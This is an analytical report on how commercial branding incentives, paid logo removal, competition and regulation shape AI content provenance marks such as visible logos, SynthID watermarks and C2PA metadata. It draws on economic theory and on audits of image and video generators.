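# Whether commercial branding incentives help or undermine AI content provenance

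## What provenance marks are, and what companies gain or lose by them

The provenance of a piece of digital media is who or what made it, with which tools, and what has happened to it since. A provenance mark is any sign, on the content or stored with it, of how that content came about. Now that anyone can produce realistic pictures, video, speech and text with AI, one main use of these marks is to show that AI was involved. The companies that offer AI generators (the providers) attach most of them. Social networks read some of the marks and pass the information on to their users, and a growing number of governments require the marks.

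Provenance marks have commercial effects for providers, whatever their public purpose. A logo on a video that millions watch is advertising. A company can charge customers to leave the logo out, or lose them to a rival that never added one. Whether these incentives make provenance more or less reliable depends a lot on the kind of mark, because customers notice only some kinds.

### How the marks work

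The simplest provenance mark is a visible one. After the model generates a picture, ordinary software draws a shape or a few words over some of the pixels. For a video, it does this on every frame. A mark that shows the generator's name or symbol is a brand logo, such as the cloud on clips from OpenAI's video generator Sora or the small sparkle on pictures from Google's Gemini. A mark that reads "AI" or something similar, without naming a company, is a neutral label. Anyone can read these marks without equipment, but anyone can also crop them off, paint over them, or add them to footage where they don't belong. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of marking methods (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), therefore treats visible marks as useful for setting norms of disclosure among people who mean no harm, but as much weaker protection against people who do.

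An invisible watermark sits in the content itself, as a faint pattern in the pixels or the sound wave, or in a text as a slight bias in the choice of words. Only a matching detector can find it. The best-known example is SynthID, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain how the version for images works. It relies on two neural networks. The encoder f takes a finished image x and returns a near-copy, f(x), that contains the pattern; the decoder g takes any image at all and returns a verdict on whether the pattern is present. Training aims at as few wrong verdicts as possible, including on images that someone has compressed, cropped or filtered in the meantime, under the constraint

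d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where d measures how different two images look to a person and ε is the largest difference the designers will tolerate. The watermark can also hold a payload, a string of bits that distinguishes one model or customer from another.

A larger ε improves the mark in almost every way. The pattern is harder to destroy and has room for more bits, but at some point customers start to see it. Gowal and colleagues write that the teams building generators compete to show off their best pictures, so watermarking "can be an afterthought" that must not reduce image quality. Commercial pressure therefore affects even marks that customers can't see.

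The mechanism for text is different. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes the model choosing each word through a small tournament among candidate words, in which pseudorandom scores decide the winners. The detector later looks for the statistical trace of those tournaments.

C2PA metadata, which companies market as Content Credentials, is a signed record stored with the file but separate from the picture. C2PA is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the open standard. According to C2PA's explainer, the generator first records assertions about the file, such as which tool made it and whether AI was involved. It adds a hash, a number computed from the content that changes if the content changes at all, and then signs the record with a private key. Other software can later recompute the hash to detect changes to the picture, and check the signature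 against the matching public key to detect changes to the record. Neither check helps if the record is missing, and C2PA concedes that people can delete it.

The usual remedy is layered marking, which combines two or more kinds of mark so that one remains if another is lost. In May 2026, OpenAI began combining C2PA metadata with SynthID watermarks on its images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) argues that metadata holds more detail, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. The C2PA standard also allows a watermark to point to a copy of the metadata stored online, so that software can recover the record if the file loses it.

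### What a mark can prove

A visible mark proves very little by itself, because a forger can add one with a drawing program. A watermark is better evidence, but it may show less than people assume. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a positive SynthID result means that Google's models created or edited all or part of the file, so a genuine photograph with a sky retouched by Google's AI can test positive. A positive result is also less reliable if forgers can copy the watermark from a marked image onto an unmarked one. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls resistance to such forgery security and distinguishes it from robustness, the ability to survive changes; a very robust watermark may still be easy to forge.

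Of the provenance marks, C2PA metadata supports the most exact conclusion, that a particular signer vouched for the record and nobody has altered the file since. How far to trust this conclusion depends on who the signer is, and the trust model in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, is based on that identity. The metadata is not evidence that the content is true, because a properly signed photograph can show a staged scene. Its presence does not by itself indicate AI either, since camera makers and news publishers use the same standard for genuine material. In October 2026 the British government announced a trial of the standard on some of its own output. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* presents the trial as a way to keep public trust.

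A missing mark of any kind never proves human origin. The generator may not have marked its output, or the content may be too plain to hold a watermark, as with very simple or abstract images. The mark may also have been lost, or the viewer may have used the wrong company's detector. *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (Southern, 2026) makes the same point about the text watermark that Anthropic planned for its Claude models. Google tells users on its help page that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the file. That can't be right as a general rule, because a watermark may escape detection after many alterations, as Google acknowledges further down the page. OpenAI handles this better by drawing no conclusion when its checker finds nothing.

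### One video, from generator to viewer

Suppose a user asks Gemini for a short, realistic video of a tornado approaching a real city, to post on YouTube. Google can mark the clip in three ways before delivering it. It embeds SynthID in each frame and separately in the soundtrack, so a detector may later find the mark in the sound but not in the picture. It also overlays a visible sparkle, unless the user has switched it off. Google introduced that option in August 2026. TechRadar reported that it covers images, video and songs except where the law requires a visible mark, as in China, and Search Engine Journal expected India, South Korea and Vietnam to be exceptions too. Google has to add the C2PA record last, because the record's hash must match the final pixels.

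A user who downloads the original file gets every mark. A screen recording keeps whatever is in the picture but loses the record. Editing software that supports the standard can sign a new record that lists the earlier one inside it. Software that does not support it may leave the old record attached to the changed video, and Gemini's checker will then report that record as invalid. Cropping can cut off the sparkle, but the watermark will usually survive. In this report, "stripping" means the loss of a mark during upload, conversion or copying, whether or not anyone intended it, and "removal" means deliberate deletion by a user or a tool. A viewer who receives a file without its marks cannot tell which has happened.

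YouTube requires users to declare realistic AI content when they upload it. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* lists a tornado moving towards a real city as an example. A declared clip receives a platform label, a notice that the network shows with the post. YouTube may also add the label itself if the file contains C2PA metadata, if the clip came from YouTube's own AI tools, or if its internal systems detect AI. In most cases, a creator can remove a label that came from YouTube's detection systems by answering "No" to the question about AI use, but the label is permanent if it is based on C2PA metadata showing that the video is fully AI-generated. An uploader who doesn't want a label therefore has more reason to remove C2PA metadata than any other mark, even though it is the most informative. YouTube says it may penalize people who repeatedly fail to disclose AI content, including by removing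 their videos.

YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced in 2026 that the label for realistic AI content would appear directly below the player on ordinary videos and over the picture on Shorts, the site's brief vertical clips. A viewer who sees no label but is still suspicious can upload a copy to Gemini if it is shorter than 90 seconds and no larger than 100 megabytes, and can do so about ten times a day. But Gemini recognises SynthID only in the output of Google's own tools, although other companies have adopted the same technology. OpenAI launched its checker for OpenAI's output alone, so the viewer has to guess the provider before choosing a detector. Gemini does read C2PA metadata from other companies' products, which would avoid this problem if the copy still contained any.

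### Four parties and their motives

The provider, the user, the platform and the viewer want different things from the marks on that tornado clip, and the provider's own wishes conflict. A brand logo is free advertising for as long as the clip circulates, but the provider can also charge users to remove it. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 image generators and found several smaller companies that used visible marks to push users towards a paid plan without them. In this practice, called paid removal, the company itself offers to leave out the visible mark for customers on a higher plan. Google's video customers had come to expect something similar. In March 2026 subscribers to its top plan, Ultra, complained of a visible mark on their videos. PiunikaWeb (2026) relayed the explanation that a fault had treated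 them as customers of the cheaper Pro plan, where the mark was automatic. Five months later Google offered the switch in Gemini, so a benefit of this kind need not stay exclusive for long.

Companies also have reasons to mark their output. Marking lets a provider present itself as responsible, and it can help protect the quality of future models. Models trained on AI output tend to get worse, which is known as model collapse, and a company that can recognise such output can keep it out of its training data. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run on most content that people share on the web, and assembling training data is one of the uses they foresee. Rijsbosch and colleagues suspect that motives like these explain why mostly large companies, many with their own platforms, attach machine-readable marks. This is plausible, but they inferred it from which companies mark their output,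 not from anything the companies told them. A company can also clean its training data with a detector that it shares with nobody, in which case viewers gain nothing.

Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that companies could also lose customers, because labels on every image could spoil users' experience and draw them to providers that ignore the rules.

Users who pay often want their work to look professional. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* notes that the sparkle could be "glaring in a presentation". *Regression*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, reports that Google's film-making tool, Flow, treated the sparkle in uploaded images as an object in the scene and animated or distorted it from frame to frame. The writer did not object to the invisible watermark, which had never caused problems. Other users worry about the disclosure penalty,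 which is the fall in trust, engagement or sales when an audience learns that content was made with AI. An invisible mark will satisfy users who only dislike seeing the sparkle, but those who fear the disclosure penalty have reason to resist any mark, even an invisible one, that ends up informing the audience.

Platforms want feeds that people trust, and in the European Union large platforms may face liability for harmful content they distribute. They also depend on the people who upload, and YouTube assures creators that a label alone doesn't affect recommendations or earnings. Many networks automatically discard metadata to save bandwidth and protect privacy, which can remove provenance information. Viewers perhaps gain the most from knowing where content came from, but they usually aren't the provider's customers and don't pay anyone for the information.

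### Promoting and informing

Whether a mark promotes a company and whether it informs a viewer are separate questions, though discussions of logos and watermarks often conflate them. The sparkle promotes Gemini to everyone who recognises it, and those people also learn that AI was used. Other viewers see only a decoration. Tom's Guide grants that the sparkle may clearly identify an AI-generated image, while Rijsbosch and colleagues doubt that average users fully understand visible marks. A neutral label informs viewers without promoting a company. An invisible watermark does neither until someone runs a detector. A news publisher's signed record may legitimately do both, and C2PA lists publishers' "brand value" among the needs that its standard serves.

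A commercial motive helps provenance if it leads more of the people who encounter AI content to learn correctly that AI made it, or lets more people confirm that genuine content is genuine. It undermines provenance if it reduces either number or leaves people with false beliefs, such as that a video without a logo must be real. Counting how often a logo appears doesn't measure this, because for a viewer to learn anything, the provider must attach a mark, the mark must survive, someone must read it and show the result, and the viewer must understand it. A motive that improves one of these steps can easily damage another. The overall chance of success is the product of the four steps' probabilities, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each step worked nine times in ten, the overall chance would be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so about a third of viewers would still learn nothing.

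The comparison also depends on what the company would have done without the commercial motive. For example, if a provider that charges to remove marks would otherwise have marked everything, selling unmarked output takes information away from viewers. If it would otherwise have marked nothing, the marks on free accounts give viewers more information, but the gain is uneven because the customers who pay for removal may well include those with the largest audiences.

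## What economic reasoning predicts

Economists developed most of the theory relevant to provenance marks long before anyone sold an AI generator. They studied when sellers tell buyers the truth about a product, why some sellers deliberately make a product worse, and what happens when a responsible firm loses customers to less responsible ones. Their answers suggest which marks providers will attach voluntarily and whose content will be unmarked.

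### When sellers disclose voluntarily

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that sellers may reveal the quality of their goods even if no law requires it. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If nobody discloses, buyers expect 50, so every seller above 50 gains by disclosing. Buyers then expect only 25 from a silent seller, so the sellers above 25 gain by disclosing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst sellers are silent.

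Suppose viewers prefer pictures made without AI. Photographers would attach proof that their work is genuine, such as a signed C2PA record from the camera. Viewers would learn to distrust any picture without such proof, so AI providers would not have to mark anything.

That has not happened, and the conditions behind the result help explain why. One condition is that proof costs nothing. If it cost 10 in the example, a seller of quality 20 would be left with 10 after disclosing. Staying silent would also bring 10, the average quality of all sellers from 0 to 20, so every seller below 20 would stay silent.

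Buyers must also know that every seller has proof to show, but many cameras and phones don't sign their pictures. Suppose AI made 20% of the pictures on a site, and none of those has a record of genuineness. If 5% of the genuine pictures have one, AI made about 21% of the pictures without a record, so a missing record is almost no evidence that AI made a picture. If 95% of the genuine pictures have one, the figure is 83%. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) argue in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a checker can deter people from deleting C2PA metadata only by treating its absence as suspicious, and that this requires everyone to attach it, including people who never use AI.

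Sellers may also stay silent when they can't tell what their audience wants, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses. For example, a design studio may not disclose its use of AI if it doesn't know whether a client likes or dislikes AI work. The post also cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Similarly, a famous news agency may see less need for signed records than a small one that readers have no reason to trust yet.

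Finally, buyers must be able to check what the seller tells them. A platform label that depends on the uploader's word fails this condition. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI content in social media, reports that one creator selected "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images. This may have been a mistake, but the completed form still looked like transparency. An uploader could also admit to a small retouch to hide that AI generated the whole picture. Similarly, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) argue in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that an AI provider can improve its reputation by announcing a watermark that outsiders cannot test.

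### A model of creators who can hide AI use

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform where an AI label puts viewers off. Each creator makes one item, either by hand, with a quality of 1, or with AI, with a quality of v and at lower cost. Viewers value labelled AI content at f × v, where f is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across creators' audiences. The platform's detector is right with probability β. If the platform requires disclosure, creators caught hiding AI use are penalised and lose some of their viewers' trust.

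Creators then sort themselves by audience. Those whose viewers most dislike AI make their content by hand, and those whose viewers mind it least use AI and disclose it. Once AI is good enough, a group in between uses it and hides that fact.

The size of these groups depends on the values assumed. Wu and colleagues illustrate their results with a detector that is right 60% of the time and a platform that keeps 30% of revenue. If AI also matches human quality at half the cost, their formulas imply that 60% of creators use AI when the platform relies on its detector alone, and 24% of all content is unlabeled AI work. If the platform instead requires disclosure and sets a high enough penalty, only 36% of creators use AI, and all of them disclose it. The platform then earns about 5% more, while creators as a group earn about 11% less.

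If AI quality rises to 1.5 times the human level, the platform's most profitable penalty leaves 21% of creators hiding their AI use, and the platform would earn slightly more with no disclosure rule. At even higher quality, the most profitable penalty is zero. A platform's commercial interest in disclosure may therefore be temporary.

An important limitation of the model is its assumption that viewers value undetected AI content at its full quality. This means they never become suspicious of unlabelled content, so unravelling can't begin. The assumption is reasonable while most genuine content has no proof of origin, but it would be wrong if signed records became normal.

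### Damaged goods

In 1990 IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that was 50% slower than its regular model. The machines were identical except that the cheaper one contained extra chips to slow it down (University of Groningen, *Damaged goods*, 2017). Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, explained such cases as price discrimination, in which the worse version attracts customers with little to spend and customers who care about quality still pay for the good one.

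A logo can work in the same way. In an invented example, a provider has 40 designers and 60 hobbyists as potential customers. Each designer values clean pictures at $30 a month and pictures with a logo at $10, while each hobbyist values them at $8 and $7. If the provider sells only clean pictures, its best price is $30, which brings in $1,200 from designers and nothing from hobbyists. If it also sells a version with a logo for $7, it can charge at most $27 for clean pictures before designers prefer the cheaper version. It then earns $1,080 from designers and $420 from hobbyists, for a total of $1,500.

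Deneckere and McAfee point out that damaging a product can leave nobody worse off, and that is true of everyone who pays in this example. Designers save $3 each, and hobbyists can now afford the product. But viewers are worse off, because the provider sells clean output to the people whose work viewers are most likely to take for professional photography.

The strategy does not always pay. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, considers a customer who values the good version at v and the damaged one at λ(v), when both cost the seller c to make. The damage is profitable if the ratio

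(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, around the price the seller would charge if it sold only the good version. In other words, the damage must hurt high-value customers proportionally more. If the logo instead took an eighth off everyone's valuation, designers would value marked pictures at $26.25. The provider could then charge them only $10.75 for clean ones, and its income from the two versions would be $850, well below $1,200. A logo probably meets the condition, because it matters far more in a client's advertisement than in a joke among friends. An invisible watermark usually doesn't, since few customers will pay to lose something they never notice.

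McAfee also assumes that the seller has market power, because in a competitive market only the better version would survive. Charging to remove a visible mark should therefore become harder as more rivals offer unmarked output for free. Google's decision to let Gemini users turn off the visible sparkle mark fits this prediction, though one decision is weak evidence.

Customers can sometimes repair the damage themselves. Sharp sold a DVD player that could play European discs but hid the button for doing so under a plastic cover on the remote control. Enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover. Customers can similarly crop off a logo, so a provider that sells logo removal has a commercial reason to make free removal difficult. This also helps provenance, but only among customers who don't pay.

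### What a mark is worth to its provider

The commercial effects of a mark can be put into one sum:

monthly gain = A + U + B − L − C

Here A is the mark's advertising value and U is the revenue from paid removal. B is the reputational, legal and data-filtering benefit, L is the profit margin lost from customers who leave, and C is the cost of running the system.

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 free users and adds a logo. All the figures are invented, and B and C are zero for simplicity. If 2% of users pay $20 a month to remove the logo, U is $400,000. If people see the logo 100 million times a month and each view is worth $0.001 in advertising, A is $100,000. If 3% of users leave and each was worth $5 a month, L is $150,000. The provider's net gain is $350,000 a month.

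An invisible mark has no advertising value, and nobody upgrades to avoid it. If it drives away the same number of users, the provider loses $150,000 a month and would need other benefits worth 15 cents per free user to break even. Assuming equal departures is pessimistic, since many users will never learn that the mark exists, but even a few departures produce a loss when the mark brings in no income. The provider therefore earns the most from the mark that informs viewers least reliably.

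A more annoying logo sells more upgrades, but it also drives more users away and leads more of those who stay to crop it out. Suppose the provider makes the logo larger, and upgrades rise from 2% to 3% of users, which adds $200,000, while departures rise from 3% to 5%, which costs another $100,000. Users crop the logo out of half the content people see, so its advertising value falls by $50,000. The provider is $50,000 better off, although viewers see half as many marks as before.

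The removal of marks from AI content also affects human creators. Wu, Hu and Chen (2025), in *AI and Human Creativity on Content Creation*, model a platform where cheap AI can drive skilled people out of the market and lower the quality of the remaining content. Marking AI content helps those people stay if the cost of human work is moderate. The marks are more effective when AI strongly complements human skill and few users remove them.

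### The fear of marking alone

The $150,000 loss in the example depends on what rivals do. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see a risk that people who generate text and fear exposure could move to a company that doesn't watermark, or run an open model on their own computers. Rijsbosch and colleagues see the same risk for image labels.

If every rival has to mark its output, most of these users have nowhere better to go. Suppose one in ten still leaves, perhaps for an open model. The monthly loss then falls from $150,000 to $15,000. If marking also spares the provider a 2% yearly chance of a $12 million fine, it saves an expected $20,000 a month, which turns the loss into a gain of $5,000. Removing the alternatives accounts for $135,000 of the $155,000 improvement, and avoiding the fine accounts for the rest.

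A voluntary agreement might achieve the same. Some benefits arise only if every provider marks its text, such as a web on which companies can easily tell AI text from human text when they gather training data. If these benefits are worth more to each provider than the customers it could win by breaking the agreement, each will keep to it once it trusts the others to do so. Otherwise, every provider does better by quietly dropping its mark, and an agreement without enforcement will fail. Liu and colleagues see little direct benefit to providers in marking text to prevent misuse, which suggests enforcement is necessary. But they doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because open models and companies in unregulated countries would remain available.

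Recent events partly support both views. In 2025 Liu and colleagues could name only one deployed text watermark, Google's. After the European Union's marking rules took effect in the summer of 2026, CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, reported that Anthropic and Google were both watermarking text and OpenAI was testing it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI applies its text watermark only in the EU or for users who choose it. A provider that feared being the only one to watermark its text would limit its watermark this way, but so would one that only wanted to avoid European fines.

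The problem may be more manageable than it looks in a market with hundreds of generators. Susser and colleagues note that a few large companies produce much of the world's AI content, so an agreement among them would cover a significant fraction of it. Some customers also want marks. Businesses that buy AI services may welcome a way to measure how much their staff use them, although the staff may object to the surveillance. A social network with its own generator wants to know how people use that tool. The incentives are worst when people make content with one company's tool and publish it on another company's site, because the toolmaker gains little from evidence that its tool was used.

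A company avoids the competitive risk if it keeps its detector private and uses it only to exclude its own output from its training data. Liu and colleagues explain that a watermark for this purpose is unlikely to bother users and need not survive heavy editing. The company gets the benefit without losing users, but viewers still learn nothing about where the content came from.

A watermark that other companies can detect helps them clean their training data too, but the provider earns nothing for this, which is the usual argument for a subsidy. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) calculates the watermark strength that is best for the whole market. This strength rises as AI output contaminates more of the training data, and it is proportional to (1 − ψ)/ψ, where ψ is the rate at which detectors succeed. Raising ψ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces this factor from 1 to 0.11, so much weaker watermarks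 would be enough if detection were better. However, the calculation concerns companies that train models, and a watermark strong enough for them may be useless to a viewer.

Apple's iTunes store, which Liu and colleagues discuss, is a more encouraging precedent. Apple sold songs with copy protection that restricted where customers could play them. In 2007 it began to drop the protection but left the buyer's identity in each file, in metadata that ordinary software could read. Customers kept buying because the songs were cheap and convenient and the mark did not interfere with their use. But the iTunes mark identified a buyer only if a song leaked, whereas an AI mark may embarrass an honest user as soon as the work is published.

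### How much reaches the viewer

A provider's gain says little about what viewers learn. Three shares that auditors can measure cover most of the steps between provider and viewer:

viewer transparency = share of AI content marked × share of that which platforms show as such × share viewers notice

For a logo, the second share is the proportion of posts that still show it. For invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata, it is the proportion for which the platform reads the mark and displays a label. The formula leaves out whether viewers understand what they notice, so it overstates what they learn.

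For illustration, if the three shares were 60%, 50% and 40%, viewer transparency would be their product, 12%. If providers marked everything, raising the first share to 100%, and the other two stayed the same, viewer transparency would reach only 20%. Commercial motives most directly affect the first share, but a company that advertises how much it marks may have done little to raise the other two.

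The first share also depends on whether one counts accounts, files or views. In the earlier example, only 2% of users paid to remove the logo. If those users attract 30% of all views, the logo is missing from 30% of what people see, and counting files or accounts would miss most of that loss.

Economic models can miss what happens after content is labeled, including whether viewers notice the label. Wu, Zhang and Mehra define transparency as one minus the probability that AI content appears without a label. In the example where AI matches human quality, a disclosure rule brings this measure to 100%. If only 40% of viewers notice the labels, transparency measured by what viewers notice is 40%.

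Susser and colleagues suggest using watermarks instead to estimate how much AI content a platform holds overall. Creators would then have little reason to evade detection, because nobody would act against individual posts. Even a weak watermark would be informative across millions of posts. Commercial pressure may well threaten this use of watermarks less than any other, but an overall estimate can't show whether a particular video is real.

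### Predictions

The theory leads to several predictions that evidence could contradict:

1. Paid removal leaves the most professional content unmarked, so visible marks will be rarer when one counts views than when one counts files.
2. Small providers will favor logos, which earn money. Companies that train models or run platforms will be more likely to add invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata.
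3. Removing a logo will become cheaper or free where several rivals offer similar generators.
4. Free removal tools will appear first for conspicuous logos. Invisible watermarks will attract fewer of them until platforms, employers or teachers start to act on detection results.
5. Creators will disclose AI use mostly to audiences that tolerate it, and will hide it more often where a label costs them more.
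6. Platforms will enforce disclosure less strictly as AI content becomes more valuable to them.
7. Signed proof that content is genuine will sell first to organizations that lose money when people doubt them. A missing record will not count against ordinary users until most genuine content has one.
8. Providers will announce new marks more readily than they let outsiders test the detectors.
9. Providers will limit unpopular marks to countries where their rivals must use them too, and fewer customers will leave there than in countries where one provider marks alone.

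## Audits of generators: which marks are attached, and by whom

Researchers can learn which generators mark their output by making images with them and inspecting the files. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (Rijsbosch et al., 2025), a Maastricht University study of 50 image generators, is the broadest such audit. It first appeared online in March 2025 and was last revised that October. Two smaller audits followed in 2026, one of commercial video models and one of the public detectors that companies offer for reading their own marks.

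### Fifty image generators

Rijsbosch and colleagues chose 50 popular tools to cover different parts of the market. They used a Google search for "AI image generation" to find ten from companies that run their own models and offer free images in Europe, including OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Midjourney. They took another 30 apps and websites from the top results on Google and in Apple's App Store, 15 from each. The last ten came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. These were the five most downloaded image models that visitors could try on the site and five demonstration apps that were popular at the time.

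They generated at least two images with each system, using its standard settings. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for "A beautiful deep fake photograph of Donald Trump in the McDonald's", to see whether any system labels only deceptive images. If a system refused, they asked for a fake photograph of the river Maas flooding Maastricht.

The researchers checked for visible marks by looking at the image. To find machine-readable marks, they read each provider's documentation and any public code, extracted the metadata, and ran C2PA's public checker. They could test for an invisible watermark only if its detector was public. Only two detectors were public, Google's and an open-source program that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use with their image models. The researchers also counted a machine-readable mark as present if the provider's documentation described one, even without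 a test to confirm it.

| Type of system | Systems | With machine-readable marks | With visible marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App or website that names another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App or website that doesn't name its model | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 9 |

Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) had machine-readable marks. Twelve of these used metadata, and five of the twelve used C2PA metadata. Four of those five also embedded a digital fingerprint, which C2PA's checker can use to look up an image's origin. Eight systems had invisible watermarks, and only Google's Gemini had both a watermark and metadata. According to the study's table, 24 systems had no mark of any kind.

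The 38% figure includes five systems that watermarked only some of their images. The other 14 of the 19 (28% of all systems) marked every image the researchers tested. Six of the eight invisible watermarks were in apps whose providers never mentioned them. The researchers found all six with the open-source program, so these watermarks probably came with a borrowed model. Some providers may not have known about them, so they are poor evidence of a commercial motive.

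Nine systems (18%) had visible marks. Four (8%) always added one, three added it only in the free version, and two left the choice to the user. None of the nine reserved its mark for deepfakes. The abstract of one version of the study gives the rate of deepfake labelling as 8%, while the abstract of the journal version, *Missing the Mark* (2026), gives 18%. The higher figure includes the five systems whose marks users could avoid.

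The three systems that put a visible mark only on free images were StableDiffusionWeb, Monet and WOMBO Dream. The researchers detected no machine-readable mark in any of them, so customers who paid to remove the visible mark probably received images with no sign that they were AI-generated. Viewers would lose much less from paid removal if the provider left an invisible watermark in the paid version.

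### Does advertising explain the pattern?

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 41 systems had no visible mark and that machine-readable marks were twice as common as visible ones. The gap was widest among companies with their own models, where eight of ten used machine-readable marks and only Craiyon and Adobe's Firefly used visible ones. If providers marked images purely to advertise, most images would have a logo and there would be no reason to add marks that only software can read. Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute the gap to the effect of visible marks on users' experience, not to cost or technical difficulty. A well-known product such as ChatGPT also has less to gain from a logo, because most potential customers have already heard of it.

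Even the nine visible marks may not all be advertising. The study's totals combine logos, icons and written labels, without separating marks that promote a brand from marks that only read "AI".

The data only moderately support the prediction that small providers would favor logos. Of the 30 apps and websites outside Hugging Face that had no model of their own or did not name one, seven (23%) had visible marks, compared with 20% of the companies with their own models. With so few systems, that difference is not meaningful. Half of the 30 had no mark at all. For most of these providers, the risk of annoying users apparently outweighed the commercial benefit of a logo.

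Some small providers may also have no practical way to label only deepfakes. They would have to build a system that recognises when a user is asking for one, which Rijsbosch and colleagues expect to be difficult and expensive for a small firm. It is simpler to label everything or nothing. Some larger companies avoided the problem by refusing to make pictures of Donald Trump.

The results fit the prediction about machine-readable marks better, since eight of the ten companies with their own models (80%) used them, compared with only 11 of the other 40 systems (28%). But the kind of mark casts doubt on one proposed motive, which is to keep a company's own output out of its training data. For that, the company needs a mark that survives until it collects images from the web. Of the eight companies, only Google and Stability AI used an invisible watermark. The other six relied on metadata, which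 many social networks remove. Reputation and regulation seem likelier motives for these six, because metadata is cheap, lets a company say that it marks its images, and prepares it for marking laws. Secret watermarks could change that conclusion, because the researchers could not find a watermark that its provider had neither documented nor made detectable.

### Counting systems and counting images

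A count of systems gives an obscure app the same weight as ChatGPT. Suppose the ten companies with their own models made 90% of all images, and every system within each group made the same number. The share of images with a machine-readable mark would then be

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 27.5% ≈ 75%

which is almost twice the share of systems. The real weights are unknown, but they are certainly very unequal: Google alone reports more than 180 billion items with SynthID watermarks, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

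Other features of the sample could mean the true figure is lower. The sample excludes people who run open models on their own computers and can leave out any mark. It includes companies with their own models only if they offered free images, so the results may not describe what paying customers receive. Testing only two images could also miss some marks. A system that marked half its images at random would produce two unmarked ones a quarter of the time, and the researchers could then have recorded it as having no mark.

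### How marks disappear between model and app

Most image apps use a model that another company trained. They either download an open model or send requests to the developer's servers through an API. Almost all the outside models that the 50 systems named came from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which both use invisible watermarks with some of their own models. But these marks were often missing when someone else ran the model. On Hugging Face, only two of ten systems had machine-readable marks. Even the official pages for Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev produced images without any.

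Whether an image carried a mark depended more on who ran the app than on who trained the model. Canva's Dream Lab used a model from Leonardo.Ai and added metadata, although Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark in images that Leonardo made with its own model. Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E, attached C2PA metadata. DaVinci, an app that listed DALL-E among its models, attached no machine-readable mark.

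The cause is partly technical. Most providers add the mark in a separate step after the model has generated the image, so a company using someone else's model must add that step itself. It has little commercial reason to do so, since it doesn't train models and its users didn't ask for a mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend building robust watermarks into the models. Apps using those models would then mark images by default, and removing the mark would take effort. The cost would also fall on a few well-funded developers instead of hundreds of small app makers.

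OpenAI has since chosen different defaults for different media. The European Broadcasting Union's overview of detectors (EBU, 2026) reports that OpenAI now embeds SynthID in material that customers generate through its API, as well as in material from ChatGPT. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that API customers must request the company's text watermark. A writing app that uses OpenAI's model will therefore produce unmarked text unless its developer requests the watermark. OpenAI may fear losing text customers more than image customers, though text is also technically harder to watermark.

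Intermediaries leave some of this work to their customers. Segmind, which offers many companies' models through one service, described its provenance system in August 2026 as "in progress, not shipped". It advised customers to check whether each model attaches C2PA metadata, a watermark, both or neither.

If every company in the chain did add a watermark, viewers would find it even harder to guess the right detector. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies running the same open model, each with its own watermark key. Someone who sees a suspicious post would have to try a hundred detectors to learn whether it came from any of those companies.

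### Video models in late 2026

By November 2026, metadata was normal in at least one part of the market, commercial video generation. For *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies bought 605 clips from 19 video models through the reseller OpenRouter. Eighteen of the models attached metadata, eight using C2PA and ten using the Chinese national standard GB 45438. The exception was ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro, although the newer Seedance models all attached C2PA metadata.

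The audit has large gaps. Nine models contributed only one clip each, the reseller refused requests for Google's Veo, and the researchers did not look for invisible watermarks.

The 38% in the Maastricht study and the 95% here also don't establish a trend, because the audits covered different media and kinds of product. Law probably explains much of the difference. The Chinese standard accompanies rules that require AI services to label their output, and the eight models with C2PA make up only 42% of the sample.

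TokenRhythm examines metadata because a reseller can charge for an expensive model and secretly deliver a clip from a cheaper version, which cost 25–79% less at the four companies compared. A signed record that names the exact version would expose the fraud. Business customers therefore have a reason to want precise marks, even if they don't care whether viewers can read them.

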